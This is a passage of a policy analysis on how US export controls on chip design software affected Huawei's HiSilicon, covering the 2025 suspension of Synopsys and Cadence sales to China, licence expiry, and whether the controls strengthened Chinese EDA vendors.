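The two controls also affect each other. Suppose that current tools would make any chip 8% faster than tools from 2019, and that TSMC's process would make it 40% faster than SMIC's (both figures are invented). Lifting only the tool control would then make Huawei's chips 8% faster, lifting only the manufacturing control 40%, and lifting both 51%. These figures assume that the old tools can handle TSMC's process. Caixin Global reports that TSMC chose GAAFETs for its 2nm generation, which tools from 2019 are unsuitable for designing. If TSMC could offer Huawei that process, design software would become a major obstacle. The tool control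 looks weak partly because the manufacturing control keeps HiSilicon at nodes that its old tools can handle.

### The argument that the controls cost little

HiSilicon has released at least one new flagship processor every year since 2023, so the controls did not stop it from designing advanced chips. In the 2023 webinar, Hutcheson came close to saying that they had ("they were stopped pretty cold", as DIGITIMES Asia reported), but went on to suggest that Huawei had made major progress with its own tools.

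Richardson and Aarne argue that analysts most likely credited the design-tool controls with damage that hardware controls had done. They cite Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought the restrictions on ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 were so successful that they inspired the controls of 2022. Richardson and Aarne reply that controls on design tools had always come with controls on hardware. Huawei, for example, also lost Intel and AMD processors and TSMC's services. They think the tool controls inconvenience Chinese chip development more than they stop it.

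The sequence of events supports the view that losing TSMC hurt Huawei more than losing software updates, since the long gap between flagships followed the loss of TSMC. Because the two losses overlapped, it is hard to blame the gap on the software controls, but it is also impossible to show that they did not contribute. During the three-year gap, HiSilicon had to move its designs to an unfamiliar foundry, and newer tools and the vendors' support engineers might have saved it months.

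Huawei mostly describes its difficulties as manufacturing problems. In May 2026 it presented its new chip method as a way around its lack of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, according to Dawn's *Huawei sidesteps US chip sanctions* (2026). He Tingbo said that because of the sanctions, the limits of shrinking transistors "arrived earlier and are tougher" for Huawei, according to Spill's *China tech giant Huawei touts new chipmaking technology to sidestep US restrictions* (2026). Discretion probably doesn't fully explain this emphasis on manufacturing. Huawei has little reason to advertise weak design tools, but its EDA chief discussed them in public in October 2026.

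Sales figures are weaker evidence of how much the controls constrained Huawei's designs. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026), which summarises a Fox News article, puts Huawei's expected chip revenue at about $12 billion for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. But revenue depends on demand and on how many chips the factories can deliver. US controls also keep many of Nvidia's AI chips out of China, so Huawei could sell more of its Ascend AI chips even if better design tools would have improved them.

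### The argument that the controls were costly

Huawei has spent years developing design software that it could otherwise have licensed. It hasn't said how many people do this work, but suppose, for illustration, that it employs 1,000 engineers. Reinsch and Junusova put the average salary of a Chinese chip design engineer at 400,000 yuan, or $56,000. At that rate, the engineers would earn about $56 million a year, less than 1% of Huawei's chip revenue in 2025. Huawei can easily afford that, and it also saves some licence fees.

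Skilled people are harder to find than money. Reinsch and Junusova count about 4,500 EDA professionals in China and 43,000 worldwide, so a team of a thousand would be more than a fifth of the country's total. Some of Huawei's tool developers could presumably have worked on its chips instead, which is a cost by the definition above, although a teardown can't reveal it.

Ageing design tools have probably also made Huawei's chips larger than they would otherwise be, though nobody has measured by how much. Larger chips mean fewer per wafer, which matters more to Huawei than to most designers because it is short of advanced wafers and can't simply order more. A modest weakness in design software therefore makes the manufacturing shortage worse.

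The lack of lawful access to GAAFET tools has probably constrained Huawei very little so far, because no foundry available to it has a GAAFET process. The restriction would start to matter before SMIC had such a process in production, since designers need the tools while the foundry is still developing the process.

Stacked processors are the best evidence that the tool controls constrain Huawei. HiSilicon's old design programs were written for flat chips, and Huawei's own specialists call design tools the greatest challenge for stacking. Without the controls, HiSilicon could have developed a design flow for stacked chips with Synopsys or Cadence, as it once did for 16nm FinFETs. The controls therefore account for some unknown part of the three to five years that He Tingbo still expects to spend on folding the main core.

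Manufacturing controls created much of this need, though. With access to TSMC's denser processes, Huawei would have had less reason to stack its phone processors so early. Losing TSMC therefore made the lack of design tools a bigger problem several years later.

### The suspension of 2025

For about five weeks in 2025, the US government cut off most of China's chip designers from new American design tools. The cutoff didn't change which foundries they could use, so it is closer to a test of tool controls alone than anything that happened to Huawei.

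Cadence received a letter from BIS on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May, and Siemens EDA received one too. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) identifies these as "is informed" letters, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters had traditionally named specific entities, but Cadence's covered design software and related technology in categories 3D991 and 3E991 whenever any party to the deal was in China. BIS's stated reason was that the exports posed an unacceptable risk of military use. The Commerce Department would not discuss the letters with the Financial Times, but said it was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China, according to Capital Brief's *US orders chip design software companies to stop Chinese sales*.

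The vendors reacted within days. A source at a Chinese chip company told Caixin Global that by 29 May customers could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, Siemens' program for layout checks, though Synopsys's software was still available. The next day Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales, deliveries and new orders, according to an internal letter described in the Taipei Times (2025). It also closed its support portal, SolvNetPlus, to Chinese customers. The ban applied even to employees of foreign companies who worked at sites in China.

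Kirkland & Ellis advised that the letters did not affect software already installed on customers' own computers, but did prohibit updates, patches and other services. HiSilicon had been in much the same position in May 2019.

The restrictions eased before they ended. Several Chinese engineers could log in to the Synopsys and Cadence portals again after a call between Presidents Trump and Xi on 5 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China*. By mid-June Synopsys was again selling some hardware and ready-made circuit designs, but not its key design tools, and it could not take on new customers, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025).

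BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, after they had restricted Cadence for 40 days and Synopsys for 34. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) links the reversal to a deal in which China agreed to relax its curbs on critical minerals. Siemens said the next day that it had restored full access, while Cadence and Synopsys were still restoring it.

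A 40-day ban is too short to show what happens when licences expire. If a customer's three-year licences expire evenly over time, about 4% of them end in any 40 days. Richardson and Aarne estimate that foundries update their design kits monthly, so a foundry would have done so once or twice during the ban. Huawei has gone more than seven years without normal supply, long enough for every ordinary licence to run out and for dozens of kit updates.

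The suspension does suggest that the restrictions hurt new chip projects first. Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told investors that they had "disrupted design starts in China". Synopsys (2025) published results below expectations that day, and Reuters reported that the shares fell nearly 18.5%. Ghazi also blamed problems at a large foundry customer, and an executive who has missed a target has reason to stress outside causes, but his explanation is plausible. A team in the middle of a project can often finish with the tools it has, but a team about to start needs to know that it will have support for the next two years. HiSilicon has had to start every project since 2019 without that assurance.

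Even a brief cut-off made customers look for alternatives. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies continued to speed up their tests of domestic tools from Empyrean and Xpeedic after the portals reopened. Investors expected Chinese vendors to benefit, and the vendors' shares rose, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, played down US controls during the suspension. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design* (Lim, 2025) reports his view that open-source design and chip packaging would help China cope. The letters changed nothing for Huawei, which already needed a licence.

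### Why the control works slowly

A company cut off from its design-software supplier still has its existing licences. It has fewer of them as keys expire, and they become less useful as new chips require functions that the old programs lack. Meanwhile, domestic tools take over more of the work. The controls constrain the company most if its licences run out before the domestic tools are ready.

A ten-year purchase in 2019 might allow all of HiSilicon's American licences to run until 30 April 2029. The design flow can be divided into eight steps, from simulation to layout checks. TechNode reported that in November 2026 Huawei tested domestic tools for two of these steps, extraction and power analysis, on a real project. If the licences do last until 2029 and, on a generous assumption, only these two tools are already good enough for a flagship processor, how much the controls constrain Huawei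 depends on how quickly domestic tools for the other six steps become good enough.

| Date | Steps covered by old licences | Steps covered by domestic tools, one more every 4 months | Steps covered by domestic tools, one more every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2028 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| May 2029 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| November 2030 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

At the faster rate, HiSilicon has adequate domestic tools for every design step about five months before its licences end, and the control never stops a project. At the slower rate, it still lacks adequate tools for three steps when the licences end, and it takes another 18 months to fill the last gap. Until then, it would have to accept worse chips, delay them or run the old programs without permission. To avoid any gap, it would need to add one new step about every five months.

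Real progress will be more uneven than this. Placement and routing is probably the hardest step, so the last replacement could take much longer than the others. Because projects last about two years, a team starting in 2028 would also have to plan to change tools halfway through.

If HiSilicon instead had ordinary three-year licences, the last of them expired in 2022, more than four years before the test with Phlexing. In that case, it must have designed its later Kirins with tools from another source.

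This delay weakens the control because American vendors lose sales at once, while the customer may not feel the full effect for years. A customer that expects a ban can also buy longer licences beforehand.

If vendors sold design tools only as a cloud service, a banned customer would have no installed copies to keep using, because the programs would run on servers that the vendor could shut off on the day of the ban. Richardson and Aarne discuss this proposal, which would include stricter identity checks. Vendors could also look for shared licences or heavy use from China. But an industry expert told them that false papers, intermediaries and VPNs, which hide a user's location, would still defeat the checks unless someone also audited customers on site.

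The proposal would not affect the programs HiSilicon already has on its own computers. It would also require other Chinese designers to put confidential chip designs on servers under American control, giving them another reason to prefer Chinese tools. Richardson and Aarne see a stronger case for checking only the cloud customers who use GAAFET tools, because few companies design GAAFET chips. That argument was more persuasive when only Samsung had a working GAAFET process. TSMC and Intel are adopting GAAFETs too, so vendors would have more customers to check.

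### Did the controls build up Chinese rivals?

Some American analysts think the controls have helped Huawei in the long run. *Backfire* (2025), from the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that the controls sped up Huawei's innovation and harmed American companies. It says the US government underestimated both Chinese government support and Huawei's ability to replace American inputs.

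Reinsch and Junusova apply a similar argument to design tools. A customer that can't buy American software has to buy a Chinese substitute, which helps the Chinese vendor improve. American vendors, which spend over 30% of their revenue on research and development, lose some of the income that keeps them ahead. That loss must be small when the ban covers one customer, but it would matter more under a lasting ban on all of China.

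Applied Materials, Onto Innovation and the design-tool trade group SEMI ESDA funded Reinsch and Junusova's paper, and companies that sell to China benefit from looser controls. Its findings are more cautious than the funding might suggest. The paper ranks workforce shortages and poor enforcement above Chinese substitution as threats to American economic security in chip design. It reports that experts think China is unlikely to develop leading tools for at least another decade.

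Their market figures support the argument only loosely. They put Chinese vendors' share of the home market at 6.24% in 2018, 11.5% in 2020 and 12.5% in 2022. That share nearly doubled in the two years that included Huawei's listing, then barely rose while the restrictions remained in force. DIGITIMES Asia reports that Empyrean's sales grew 38% in 2022, more than twice as fast as the Asia-Pacific market, but reached only $110 million.

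This growth may have been slow because the control was selective. Most Chinese designers could still buy from Synopsys and Cadence, so, unlike Huawei, they had little reason to risk an expensive chip on unproven domestic software.

Xu, the Huawei chairman who announced the 14nm tools, has endorsed the idea that controls backfire. When asked how Huawei came up with LogicFolding, he said that without American pressure "we wouldn't have done something like this", and he thanked the United States for enabling China's chip industry to grow. Tom's Hardware quotes the interview in *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*, and Udinmwen (2026) reported it on 3 June in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*.

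Xu has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that its controls don't work. Taken literally, the remark means that Huawei would have followed a different path if free to choose, which suggests that the controls as a whole did constrain it. Xu was talking about the entire chip industry, so the remark is weak evidence about design tools in particular.

The main reply to the argument that the controls backfired is that China wanted to replace foreign technology long before 2019. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of chipmaking equipment, cites a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency and a 2015 government roadmap with detailed targets for domestic market share. Design software has a similar history. According to Reinsch and Junusova, a state programme that began in the 1990s gave 100 million yuan to seven design firms, including Empyrean.

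CSIS accepts that the controls made China more eager for domestic suppliers. The memory maker YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology, with more than 800 people working on it full time, although no significant controls yet applied to the company. But eagerness alone does not produce better technology. Controls can also deprive Chinese suppliers of foreign parts and expertise, and China made rapid progress in solar cells and electric cars without such controls. CSIS names smartphone chip design as one of the fields that earlier controls set back, though it doesn't separate the effect of losing design tools from the effect of losing TSMC.

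Evidence about equipment applies only partly to software, which requires no precision optics or rare components. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint Research thinks design software is technically easier to develop than other chipmaking tools, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's article. Chinese vendors still have far fewer resources than their rivals. Reinsch and Junusova estimate that the Chinese vendors spend $270 million a year on research, out of about $4.6 billion worldwide. One of them, Empyrean, lost access to American design tools when BIS added it to the Entity List in December 2024.

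The controls almost certainly sped up Huawei's switch to Chinese design tools. Huawei once had American tools from two vendors for nearly every step, so without the ban it would have had little reason to spend years linking Chinese programs into a toolchain. But even if the controls led to better Chinese tools, they may still have left Huawei with worse chips than it would otherwise have had. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* describes an emerging consensus that US controls held back China's chip industry in the short term, but that their later effects are less certain. For design software, those effects depend largely on whether Chinese vendors can win customers who can still buy from Synopsys and Cadence.
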